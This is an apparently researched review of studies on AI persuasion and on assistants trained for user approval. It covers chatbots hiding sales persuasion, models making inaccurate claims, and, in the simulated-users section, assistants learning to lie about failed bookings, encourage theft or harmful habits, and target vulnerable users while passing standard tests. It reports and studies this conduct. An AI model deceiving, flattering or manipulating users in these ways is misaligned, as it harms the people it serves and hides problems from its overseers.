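If recommenders have had small effects because ranking is a weak tool, a conversation should influence people more than a ranked list of the same items does. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro tested this with books in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026). Two larger projects led by Kobi Hackenburg, of the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, compared AI conversations about politics with fixed messages and with human persuaders. All three projects varied some features of the conversation separately, so their results give some idea of which features matter.

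### A bookshop with a search box or a chatbot

Salvi and colleagues built an online shop with 5,495 Kindle books and asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read eBooks to choose a book to receive after the experiment. A random fifth of the books people saw were sponsored, so the sponsored books suited people no better than the others. Someone who ignored promotion would therefore choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

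One group used an ordinary search engine, which returned up to 50 books on five pages, with two sponsored books at the top of each page. The other groups described what they wanted to a chatbot, which ran on one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The chatbot searched the same catalogue and showed five books per search, with the sponsored one first. For one of these groups, it used the books' original descriptions and was not told to favour any of them. For the other three, the researchers told the model to persuade people to choose the sponsored books.

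| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Change in share keeping the book after debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% | -1.2 points |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% | -3.2 points |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% | about -5 points |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% | -5.0 points |
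| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% | about -5 points |

People who used the search engine chose a sponsored book 22.4% of the time, which was not significantly more than chance. With a chatbot that only placed sponsored books first, the rate was 26.8%, not significantly different from the search engine's. When the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people, the rate rose to 61.2%. All five models had similar effects.

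The chat format may still have a small effect of its own. The reported standard errors imply a confidence interval of about -2 to 10 points for the difference, and the two groups also saw different numbers of books at a time. But even 10 points is less than a third of the 34 points that the instruction to persuade added.

The instruction changed both the system's objective and what it wrote. Descriptions of sponsored books became 67 words longer than descriptions of the others, and the models tailored the pitch to the customer far more often. They also attached caveats and warnings to the alternatives, or described them flatly. A search engine can move a rival book down the page, but it can't write a flat description of it. The models rarely made outright false claims. People were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the model had described the others unenthusiastically, but this is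 only a correlation, because the researchers didn't assign the tactics at random.

No group saw a ranked list with descriptions that someone had rewritten to sell the sponsored books. Such a list might have achieved part of the same gain without any dialogue. The search engine was also a weak version of a recommender, because it promoted random books. A real shop would promote sponsored books that each customer was likely to want, and would probably sell more of them than 22.4% suggests. (So would a real chatbot, as Salvi and colleagues point out.)

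Even so, the result is close to what the direct test imagined in the previous section would produce, so it is evidence against a general resistance to influence. But people's preferences among unfamiliar books are about as weak as preferences get, so the experiment provides little evidence about resistance where attitudes are firm.

### Labels, concealment and a dollar

Salvi and colleagues recruited two more groups a few weeks after the first three. They warned one group that the chatbot would promote certain products, and labeled those products "Sponsored". In this group, 55.5% still chose a sponsored book, not significantly fewer than without the label. For the other group, the researchers told the models to persuade people without letting them notice. The models then wrote about the books more evenly, and 40.7% of people chose a sponsored one. Hiding the persuasion therefore made it less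 effective, but the figure was still about 14 points higher than when the chatbot only placed sponsored books first.

After choosing, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books they thought the system had favoured. The detection score in the table is the average share of the books each participant named that were sponsored, counted as zero for anyone who noticed no bias. With the openly persuasive chatbot, only 22.3% noticed any bias, though those who did were usually right about which books it had promoted. When the model hid its persuasion, 14.6% noticed bias.

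The labelled group's score of 35.1% seems low for people who had read a warning and seen the labels. Salvi and colleagues suggest that participants noticed the label but didn't connect it with the chatbot's arguments. The question may also have lowered the score, since people may not think of an open advertisement as bias.

The researchers then offered everyone a choice between the book and one dollar. Between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book, with no significant differences between groups. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbot had produced genuine conviction, because people it had merely pressured would have taken the money more often. The inference is reasonable, but about two-thirds of participants preferred a dollar to books that cost $7.40 on average, so most can't have wanted their book very much. With about 400 people in each group, the test could also have missed a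 difference of several percentage points.

Participants got the same offer again after learning which books were sponsored and what the experiment was about. Among those who had talked with a persuasive chatbot, the share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points. Only about a third had kept it at first, so roughly one in seven of those people changed their mind. The share fell at least as much in the group that had seen labels all along.

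All of these measures concern a single choice, so they don't show whether the chatbot changed anyone's preferences. The researchers didn't check whether someone it had steered towards a fantasy novel wanted more fantasy novels afterwards. The experiment shows that an AI system with a sales target can redirect choices that people don't care much about, and that most people won't notice.

### A conversation compared with 200 words

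Political opinions should be harder to change than a choice of novel. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran three experiments on UK adults' political opinions. A total of 42,357 people took part, many of them more than once, which brought the participant count to 76,977.

Each participant rated how much they agreed with a position on a political issue, on a scale from 0 to 100. They then discussed it with one of 19 language models, which the researchers had told to argue for the position, and rated their agreement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. Participants had to exchange only two messages with the model to get paid, but the conversations lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes on average.

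Some participants instead read a persuasive message of about 200 words written by one of the models. A message by GPT-4o moved opinions by 6.1 points, and a conversation with it moved them by 2.9 points more. A message by GPT-4.5 moved opinions by 6.9 points, and a conversation added 3.6. Hackenburg and colleagues report these gains from conversation as 41% and 52%, although 2.9 is almost 50% of 6.1.

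The fixed message alone had about five times the effect of the average presidential advertisement, which Coppock and colleagues measured at 1.2 points. Most of the influence in these experiments therefore didn't depend on conversation. The message probably had a larger effect than the advertisements partly because people were judging policies rather than two famous candidates. Another reason may be that a text can include material that a short advertisement can't.

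It isn't clear why conversation added to this. A person who talks with a model can raise objections and get answers, but she also spends longer on the subject and reads more. In Hackenburg's later experiments, a single AI reply averaged 294 words, more than the fixed message in this study. To isolate the benefit of conversation, researchers would have to compare it with a fixed text of the same length, which this study didn't do.

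The conversation's advantage over the fixed message also faded. When the researchers asked participants from the first experiment for their opinions again a month later, the effect of the GPT-4o conversation had fallen from 8.8 points to 3.2, and the effect of the message had fallen from 6.1 to 3.0. The estimates are uncertain enough that the conversation could still have had an advantage of about a point. About a third of the conversation's effect remained, compared with half of the message's. On a second set of issues, which had no fixed message for comparison, 42% of the conversation's effect remained.

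### Better writers and better selection

All the models in these experiments used the same chat format and had the same general instruction to persuade, but their effects varied widely. The smallest model, with half a billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), moved opinions by about 1.2 points, which was barely distinguishable from zero. Llama 3.1 405B, about 800 times larger, moved them by more than 8 points, and a March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved them by almost 12. A model instructed to persuade therefore also has to write well enough to do it.

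A model's size explains only part of how persuasive it is. On average, models trained with ten times as much computing power were 1.6 points more persuasive. But the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, even though the researchers believed the two were the same size. The main difference between them was the later stage of training, in which developers shape how a model behaves. OpenAI doesn't publish the details, so outsiders can't tell which change made the new version more persuasive, or whether anyone at the company intended it.

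Hackenburg and colleagues also trained models specifically to persuade, using a score based on measured changes in opinion, which the re-ranking experiments on feeds lacked. They trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a person's opinion would change, given the conversation so far. At each turn, the assistant drafted at least 12 replies, and the participant saw only the one that the reward model scored highest.

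Selecting among drafts added 2.32 points to the 7.3-point average effect of open models, whose weights anyone can download. It made a small model that can run on a laptop about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. For the leading commercial models, selection added an average of only about 0.63 points to an effect of 9.8, and one of the two experiments found no gain. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models' drafts were too similar for selection to make much difference. A simpler method, which trained open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations, had no significant effect.

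These figures fit the earlier selection formula, in which the gain from choosing depends on how much the options vary. Writing the drafts contributed much more than choosing among them, and a recommender has no equivalent of the 7.3 or 9.8 points that the models achieved before any selection. Selection could add more than it did here, because the reward model compared only drafts that followed the same assigned strategy and couldn't switch to a better one.

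### What knowing the user adds

Hackenburg and colleagues tested in three ways whether an assistant is more persuasive when it has more information about the user. In the first experiment, they gave some models the participant's initial rating and written explanation of it. In the later experiments, they also trained models and reward models on this information and nine other details, including age, education, ideology and party.

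Personalization added an average of 0.43 points (confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64) to an effect of 8.5 points, and no personalization method added more than 1 point. The experiments were large enough to measure this increase precisely, so it is real but small. This result casts doubt on the idea that an assistant's main advantage over a recommender would be detailed information about each user.

Having a participant's reasons beforehand added little. The comparison doesn't show whether adapting to the user during the conversation helps, because the models without personal data could also adapt, by replying to what the participant typed or asking for her reasons.

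There is some evidence that asking people for their views doesn't help a model persuade them much. In one study, researchers assigned each conversation one of eight strategies, including one modelled on deep canvassing, the listening approach that worked for Kalla and Broockman's human canvassers. Models told to use this strategy, drawing out people's views first, were less persuasive than models told simply to be as persuasive as possible. The technique may depend on a human listener, or the models may have imitated it badly.

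In the bookshop, by contrast, customers were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the model had tailored its pitch to them. That was only a correlation, and customers who say a lot about their tastes may be both easier to tailor a pitch to and more willing to take advice. But personalization could matter more for shopping than for politics, because an argument for a policy may work about equally well on most people, while a recommendation of a horror novel is useless to someone who hates horror.

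### More claims, and fewer of them true

The most effective of the eight strategies was to give people a lot of facts and evidence. It moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the basic instruction to be persuasive. To find out why, Hackenburg and colleagues used GPT-4o to count the checkable claims in each conversation, and had professional fact-checkers verify a sample of the counts. Across strategies, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Changes that made a model more persuasive, including the use of a reward model, usually also made it produce more claims.

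The researchers randomly assigned the strategies but not the number of claims, so something else about the information-heavy conversations could have caused part of the effect. The correlation between claims and persuasion is also imprecisely estimated, with an interval from 0.09 to 0.99. Still, the explanation that more claims make a conversation more persuasive fits the small effect of personalization, since facts that persuade one person will often persuade another.

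Many of the models' claims were inaccurate. The automated fact-checker rated 81% of all claims as more accurate than not, but only 62% when the March 2025 version of GPT-4o followed the information strategy, compared with 78% when it followed the other strategies. GPT-4.5 showed a similar drop. Selecting the most persuasive replies also made the open models slightly less accurate.

False claims don't seem to be why people were persuaded. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. The inaccuracy more likely arises because a model pushed to supply many facts runs out of accurate ones. This is still worrying, because someone who optimizes a system for persuasion may make it less truthful without intending to.

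Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of combining the best model, strategy and training. They used part of the data to predict which conversations would be most persuasive, then measured the effect in the rest. The top 500 conversations moved opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who had initially disagreed. These conversations contained about 22 claims each, of which 30% were inaccurate.

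### Debaters and typing speed

If AI is persuasive because of the volume of information it provides, it should lose its advantage over people when it has to write as little and as slowly as they do. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* by having AI systems and human persuaders argue for the same ten policy positions in a text chat. The researchers didn't tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

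The strongest human persuaders were 56 competitive debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters picked the issues, spent an average of eight paid hours researching them, held practice conversations and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinions by 8.3 points compared with a control group that chatted about a neutral topic. The AI systems, which used the information strategy from the earlier study, beat the debaters by 4.6 points (confidence interval 3.1 to 6.1). They beat the winners of an online persuasion tournament and ordinary online workers by more.

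Forty-three of the debaters then came back for two four-hour coaching sessions. They could talk with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how far each of their conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with more facts. Their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which was not statistically significant, and AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

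The researchers also tested the AI with its message length and speed held close to the debaters'. Without those limits, the AI's messages averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write. Under the limits, the AI did as well as the coached debaters, with a difference of 0.0 points and an interval from -1.7 to 1.6. It made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Participants' ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned from it fell by about 12 points out of 100. Their ratings of how enjoyable it was and how well it had understood them fell by roughly half as much.

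This is the best evidence that the amount of information matters, because the researchers imposed the limit themselves rather than just observing which conversations contained more facts. It also suggests that the AI wasn't especially good at choosing words. But they changed length and speed together, so the result doesn't show which mattered more. A long reply that arrives instantly may give people less time to think of objections.

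The number of claims can't be the whole explanation either. The reported increase of 1.6 claims, or 54%, implies that the coached debaters made only about four or five claims per conversation. The slowed-down AI made more than twice as many and was no more persuasive, so the debaters' individual claims must have been more persuasive, or the debaters must also have persuaded people in other ways.

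The medium also caused part of the debaters' handicap. They produced about 34 words a minute (54 words in 95 seconds), and people talk several times faster than that. The platform stopped them from pasting in prepared text or typing while they waited for a reply. Face to face, an expert might match much more of the AI's output, though an AI system could talk too.

### Asking for money

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether AI could get people to act. They recruited 18 canvassers from a British fundraising firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. Each participant had a text conversation with a canvasser or Claude Opus 4.6, then chose how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. The researchers told the model to explain what individual donations achieve.

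Compared with a neutral conversation, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. The AI persuaded somewhat more people to give, and those who gave also gave more. These donations make it less likely that participants in such experiments merely report the opinions they think the researchers want to hear. But the amounts were tiny, people had only just received the money, and the canvassers were working in text, which is not how they usually raise money.

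In September 2026, about four and a half months after the donation experiment, the researchers contacted everyone again. Participants received another £1 and could give some of it away. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on this new decision.

Opinions on the policy issues had also mostly drifted back. Among the people who answered again, after a median of ten months, the effect of a single conversation with AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of one with a human persuader from 7.3 to 0.4. AI's remaining effect was small but still statistically significant, with an interval from 0.4 to 3.3. If fast, dense replies worked only by overwhelming people, we would expect AI's influence to fade faster than that of human persuaders, but it did not.

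### Which limits on recommenders matter most?

These experiments best support the explanations that recommenders have small effects because of their objectives and because they cannot write. In the bookshop, replacing search with chat made little difference until the researchers gave the chatbot something to sell. In the political experiments, the same instruction had almost no effect with a weak model and a large effect with a strong one. Having only a crude model of the user seems less important, at least for politics, because detailed personal information added little. None of the researchers trained a system to influence people over several conversations, so the effect of a longer horizon is unknown.

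Volume matters in a conversation even though a feed also shows people a great deal of material, because the posts in a feed come from many authors and concern many subjects. Someone who scrolls for an hour may read far more than a participant in a nine-minute conversation, but few of the posts will support the same conclusion about the same policy. A recommender could collect such posts if people had written enough of them, whereas an assistant can write as many arguments as are needed.

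The absolute sizes of the effects are less certain than the comparisons. In the 2026 experiments, ordinary online workers with no training or preparation moved strangers' opinions by 4.7 points, several times the effect of a professional presidential advertisement. The setting evidently made persuasion easy for everyone. Researchers had recruited and paid the participants, who mostly read what they received and had nobody arguing the other side. People who choose their own subjects and can close the window at any time might react differently, and measuring the difference would require evidence from everyday use.

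Every condition that produced a large effect also instructed the system to persuade. That is realistic for an assistant that a shop or campaign uses to win people over, but most users of a general assistant haven't asked it to change their minds. The plain bookshop chatbot, which had no such instruction, described sponsored and other books in much the same way and hardly affected which ones people chose. But this shows only that the models didn't favour randomly chosen books, which nobody had trained them to sell. Developers do train assistants to win users' approval, and that training could push their replies in a consistent direction without any instruction to persuade.

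## Does training on user approval lead assistants to influence users?

An optimist can fairly respond to the experiments on instructed persuasion by arguing that an assistant trained for approval only has to please people, which seems very different from changing their minds. How much the two differ depends on what people approve of, because training makes an assistant do more of it, and on how repeated exposure to it affects them.

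### From a thumbs-up to a changed model

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates the models behind ChatGPT. In the reinforcement learning stage, the model writes replies to a prompt, several reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated replies more likely. The signals cover whether a reply is correct, safe and helpful, and whether users like it.

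Many of these signals come from reward models. When people choose between two replies, the developer fits a score to each reply so that the scores predict the choices. In the usual formula, the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that someone prefers reply A to reply B is

1 / (1 + e^(−*d*))

where *d* is A's score minus B's. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 1 gives 73%.

Training on these scores can turn people's slight preference for one kind of reply into a model's strong tendency to write it. Suppose 55% of people prefer an agreeable reply to a candid one, which makes the agreeable reply's score about 0.2 higher. Developers typically maximize the score minus a penalty, weighted by β, for differing from the original model. If the original model wrote both replies equally often, the optimal model would write the agreeable one with odds of e^(0.2/β) to 1. With β at 0.1, that is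 about 7.4 to 1, or 88% of the time. Real training also uses other signals and doesn't reach this optimum, but a nearly even split in people's preferences can still produce a model that usually agrees.

The people who rate replies have mostly been paid and follow written guidelines, whereas end users react to their own conversations for their own reasons. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a chatbot on the hearts that users can attach to its messages. Users give a heart to a single reply without comparing it to another, so the reward model predicts the probability that a reply will get one. Only about one message in a thousand received a heart. Hearts were concentrated in conversations about bonding with the AI, recommendations and personal writing, and people often used them to end a chat warmly. They seldom gave one to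 a refusal, even when refusing was right.

An assistant also usually has no information about the paid rater who will judge its reply, so training on raters' judgements can only favour whatever pleases raters on average. It may have a lot of information about an end user, from the conversation or from stored memory of earlier ones, so training on user approval can favour different behaviour with different people.

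If each reply gets its own rating, training is myopic. Developers can lengthen the horizon by adding up or averaging the ratings over a whole conversation, or by scoring replies on a later event, such as whether the user writes again or comes back the next day. Han and colleagues warn that very long-term signals, such as whether users stay, can be much harder to model.

### An experiment with simulated users

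*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test of where such training can lead. The researchers had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training, talk with language models playing users, which rated its replies from 1 to 10. They treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as if they had received a thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as if they had received a thumbs-down, trained the model on both groups, and repeated the process with the updated model.

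The conversations were of four kinds:

| Conversation | What raised the ratings | What the assistant learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk about problems such as gambling, drinking or theft | Support for the habit | Encourage it and leave out the harm |
| Booking a flight, hotel, event or restaurant with a tool that always failed | Not hearing about the failure | Claim that the booking had worked, or steer the user away from it |
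| Advice on whether to try something harmful | A good experience after trying it | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users went ahead |
| Political questions | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a lottery habit was thinking of taking medicine from work and selling it to pay for tickets. The trained assistant called her plan clever and told her to watch the inventory so that nobody would notice.

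Before this training, the model almost never behaved harmfully except in some of the advice conversations, although it already tended to agree with users about politics. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. Williams and colleagues found the same pattern in Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest of which had 27 billion parameters.

The advice conversations come closest to what Russell feared from recommenders. The users hadn't made up their minds, so the assistant had no opinion to echo. If a user tried the harmful behaviour, the simulation gave her a good experience and she rated later replies more highly, so training favoured replies that changed what users did.

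Real users don't all react like this, especially in therapy, where many would value an uncomfortable truth. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy conversations with a mixed population, in which most users rewarded good advice and a minority rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when that minority was 2% of users, the assistant learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while behaving properly with everyone else.

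In that test, the assistant could read notes on each user's character, which described the vulnerable ones as gullible or dependent on the therapist. Further tests, in which half the users were vulnerable, showed that it could distinguish the two groups with much less information. When the researchers made favourite colour the only difference between the groups, it learned to use a preference for red over blue. When both groups opened with identical messages, so that it could distinguish them only from the conversation itself, it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with other users.

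Personal details made little difference in the political experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, where the model had to argue for an assigned position with every user. These details mattered more in the simulations because they indicated which users would reward which behaviour.

The researchers tried two safeguards. One mixed ordinary safety training into every round. It did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even at up to three-quarters of the data, but it made the models look better on standard tests. The other used a second model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but unevenly. In the booking conversations, the assistant stopped lying about failures and instead steered people away from booking, which the filter often missed.

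Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often failed to distinguish the harmful models from the original. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the difference in scores disappeared. A developer who relied on these tests could release such a model without knowing that it harmed a small group of users.

### What simulated users leave uncertain

Williams and colleagues designed the vulnerable users so that harmful replies would please them, so the experiment shows that an assistant can learn through training to find and exploit such people if they exist, but not how many there are. The researchers acknowledge that it is unrealistic for a booking tool to fail every time or for harmful choices to lead to good experiences. They thought that collecting feedback from real people in these situations would be costly and possibly unethical.

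Real feedback is also much sparser. If 2% of users are vulnerable and people react to one message in a thousand, as they do at Meta, only one message in 50,000 gets a reaction from a vulnerable user. A service that handled 100 million messages a day would still collect about 2,000 of these reactions daily, but it would have to learn from them amid a lot of noise.

Williams and colleagues trained models over conversations of up to ten steps and saw no significant increase in harmful behaviour compared with one or two steps. They attribute this to unstable training and expect better training methods to make manipulation more effective.

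They call the behaviour "feedback gaming" because the assistant mostly exploited reactions that users already had. They reserve "tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes, such as to a person's values, and don't claim to have found any.

Some evidence from real people makes the simulations more credible. Williams and colleagues cite a study from the same year in which Jiaxin Wen and others found that training on human feedback taught models to mislead the people judging their answers to factual and coding questions. Those people were standing in for paid raters and weren't asking about their own lives, which should have made them harder to exploit.

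### Training on the reactions of real users

Meta's experiment with hearts is closer to ordinary use. Han and colleagues trained three versions of a large Llama model that differed only in the weight given to a predicted heart, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 in all three. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from real users. Compared with the version that gave hearts no weight, the version with a weight of 0.1 got 9.7% more hearts and the version with a weight of 0.3 got 28% more.

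Both versions scored lower on helpfulness and safety than the one that ignored hearts, and the third lost the most helpfulness. Most visibly, the chatbot became more positive and bubbly. When training put too much emphasis on hearts, it also learned to repeat closing lines that attracted them, such as "Bye! Sending Love!" These changes were much milder than those in the simulations, perhaps because Meta continued to reward safety. Still, they confirm that training on a reaction as rare as a heart can change how a chatbot behaves towards everyone.

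In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI, the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing the update within days.

The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes that included updates to memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and said that each change had looked beneficial on its own, so the episode can't show how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings.

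It does show how user approval can distort a developer's decisions as well as a model's training. Before the release, a few users tried the update and seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead because of the users' positive reactions. OpenAI had used user approval to help train the model and then used it again in deciding to release it. OpenAI's account doesn't report whether the update changed what anyone believed or did.

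Unlike those two companies, Chai Research was primarily trying to keep people talking. It runs an app where people chat with artificial friends, mentors and fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company trained a reward model to predict whether a user would continue the conversation and whether they would ask for a different reply. The chatbot then drafted four replies to each message, and the user saw the one the model scored highest.

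After 30 days, retention among new users was 30.3% higher than without the reward model, with an uncertainty of about 4.5 points. This is a relative increase, so if 10% of users would have stayed without the reward model, about 13% would have stayed with it. Users' reasons for returning apparently differed from their reasons for continuing a conversation. A reward model that predicted only whether the conversation would continue made conversations 23.6% longer and raised retention by 12.1%. One that predicted only whether the user would accept the reply raised retention about twice as much, by 24.7%, although it made conversations only 3.6% longer.

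Irvine and colleagues got these gains from a small model that they didn't retrain, by choosing among its drafts. A company could probably achieve more by training a better model directly. But Irvine and colleagues measured use rather than attitudes, so the experiment shows only that a chatbot can make people return more often, and people also return to things that are good for them.

### What agreement does to people

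None of these companies reported whether a more agreeable assistant changes its users' judgment. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first compared 11 leading models with human advisers. On general requests for advice, the models endorsed what the user had done or planned to do 48% more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are in the wrong. The community had decided that every one of these posters was in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

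In the most realistic of three experiments, 800 Americans recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a version of GPT-4o over eight rounds of chat. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), the model was instructed to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable for half the participants, and as unreasonable and morally unacceptable for the other half.

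People who talked with the approving model rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right, on a scale from 1 to 7, than people who talked with the disapproving one. They were also 0.49 points less willing to apologize, improve the situation or change their own behaviour. The differences were larger in the other two experiments, in which 1,605 people imagined themselves in someone else's dispute and read a single reply. In letters to the other person in the dispute, 75% of participants who had received disapproval apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval.

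A difference of 1.04 points on that scale is about 17 points on a scale from 0 to 100, which is larger than the effect most models had when arguing about politics. But it is the difference between people who received approval and people who received disapproval. If both moved people equally, each would account for less than 9 points, but disapproval may account for more than half of the difference. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral comparison, partly because people often took neutral replies as approval.

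Although these models were also following instructions, the approving model endorsed users' actions about as often as ordinary commercial models did without any instruction. The experiment therefore gives a fair idea of how taking a quarrel to an ordinary assistant of that period differs from taking it to a critic. Few people disapprove as consistently as the other model did, so the difference between an assistant and a typical friend is probably smaller.

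Participants also preferred the approving model. In the live chat, they rated its replies about 9% higher in quality, trusted it 8 to 9% more and said they were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions. They answered just after one conversation, and nobody checked whether they did use it again. But developers train on signals similar to these ratings, which were higher for the model that left people less willing to make peace.

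Anthropic has found a similar pattern in real ratings of its assistant, Claude. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations that could lead someone to form false beliefs, hand over a moral judgment or let the assistant make a personal decision for them. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of this got a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, and it too sometimes scored the riskier reply higher. They say this may reflect a real wish to defer to someone else rather than a mistake by the raters.

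No single study has trained a model on real users' approval and then measured whether the model changed its users. Cheng and colleagues show that people reward agreement and that agreement affects their judgment, but they didn't train a model on those rewards. Meta and OpenAI trained on real reactions and saw their models change, but they didn't report effects on users' judgment. There is reasonable evidence for each step, but the size of the combined effect is unknown.

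### Firmer views rather than new ones

Because people often reward agreement, training an assistant on user approval is unlikely to convert users to any particular opinion. It is more likely to make them surer of what they already think and more reliant on the assistant. Agreement can do this without any persuasive argument, because people treat it as evidence.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 60% chance that she was right in a quarrel with her sister. She asks a friend, who would take her side 80% of the time if she was right and 40% if she was wrong. By Bayes' theorem, her confidence rises to 75% if the friend takes her side and falls to 33% if the friend doesn't. Averaged over many people in her position, confidence stays at 60%, because the rises and falls cancel out.

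Now suppose she asks an assistant that would take her side 90% of the time if she was right and 85% if she was wrong. Its support is weak evidence and should raise her confidence only to 61%. But if she thinks the assistant is as discerning as her friend, her confidence rises to 75%. The assistant sides with 88% of users in her position, so if they all make this mistake, their average confidence rises to about 70%, although they have learned almost nothing about who was right.

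Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues seem to have made a similar mistake. They often described the approving model as objective, fair or honest. When the researchers varied whether people believed a reply came from a human or an AI, those who thought the source more objective responded more strongly to its approval. People trusted the reply less when they thought it came from an AI, but this didn't significantly reduce its effect on their judgment.

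If both sisters consult the assistant, each may become more certain that the other owes her an apology. Averaging their views would hide this change because they moved in opposite directions. An experimenter would have to compare each person's view with the one she started with, or ask how certain she was.

Some of the feed experiments could detect whether people's views became firmer. The Meta experiments measured polarization, which rises when both sides become more extreme, and Liu and colleagues analysed people by their initial politics. These studies mostly found no effect, which is good evidence that a few weeks of a different feed don't entrench people's politics. It is much weaker evidence about assistants, because a recommender, unlike an assistant, has nothing to show a particular woman that takes her side against her sister. People also have parties, newspapers and friends to tell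 them that their politics are right, so one more supporter may add little. An assistant's support may matter more in a private quarrel, where few others give an opinion.

The feed experiments mostly didn't measure reliance either. Someone who feels vindicated after a conversation with an assistant may ask it first next time, and then hear less from people who know both sides. If this becomes a habit, it is a kind of preference change, though Cheng and colleagues' evidence for it is based on what people said they would do.

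However, user approval doesn't always reward agreement. Someone who asks for working code or a train time will soon find out if the answer is wrong, and OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something has gone wrong. At Meta, replies that scored well for hearts also tended to score well for helpfulness. Sharma and colleagues found that the riskiest conversations were concentrated in relationships, lifestyle and health, where users often strongly want one answer and can't quickly check it.

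### Does an agreeable system have any reason to change people?

Groff doubted that recommenders would gain much from changing users when they could show them what they already liked. The same doubt applies to assistants, perhaps more strongly, because an assistant can write a reply to suit anyone, while a recommender may have nothing that suits an unusual user. If agreement earns approval, an assistant can agree with each user's existing views, and trying to change those views would only risk a thumbs-down. This is probably right for most conversations in which people rate single replies, and it is a good reason not to expect assistants to push everyone towards the same views.

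But this argument covers only the influence that training rewards, and an assistant can also influence users as a side effect. If an assistant agrees with a user because agreement scores well, she may become more certain of her view even though the score doesn't depend on her certainty. Giving people what they like was the harmless alternative to changing them with recommenders, but an assistant that does this can still change people, because one thing they like is being told they are right.

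The argument also fails when the user has no settled view. In the simulated advice conversations, the assistant gained by pushing undecided people towards whichever choice led to better ratings later. The argument fails again when the truth is unwelcome, as it was when a booking didn't go through. The assistant could then keep the user happy only by misleading her or persuading her to want something else.

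Rewarding an assistant for longer-term results adds another incentive to influence people. If a developer scores one on whether users come back, the assistant gains from making them trust it and turn to it first. Agreeing with them now may be an easy way to do both. Something similar could happen without long-term rewards if a developer keeps retraining on current users' ratings, because people who dislike flattery may leave and the next version would learn from those who stayed.

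Developers have responded partly by changing what they test. After withdrawing its update, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch, even when users' ratings looked good. Google has published results on manipulation for its Gemini 3 Pro model. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) extends that work with experiments on public policy, finance and health in the United States, Britain and India. The experiments measure how often a model uses manipulative tactics and whether it changes what people believe and do. Tests like these could detect behaviour that the standard benchmarks missed in the simulations, if they include the kinds of users and questions that trigger it.

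Training has changed too. According to Sharma and colleagues, developers now often add artificial examples based on written principles, although human feedback is still central. It is hard to tell from public evidence how much this has helped. Cheng and colleagues tested their 11 models between March and August 2025, so newer ones may be less sycophantic. But in the feedback Claude's users submitted, conversations with a moderate or severe risk became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't say why, though a change in who gave feedback could explain it.

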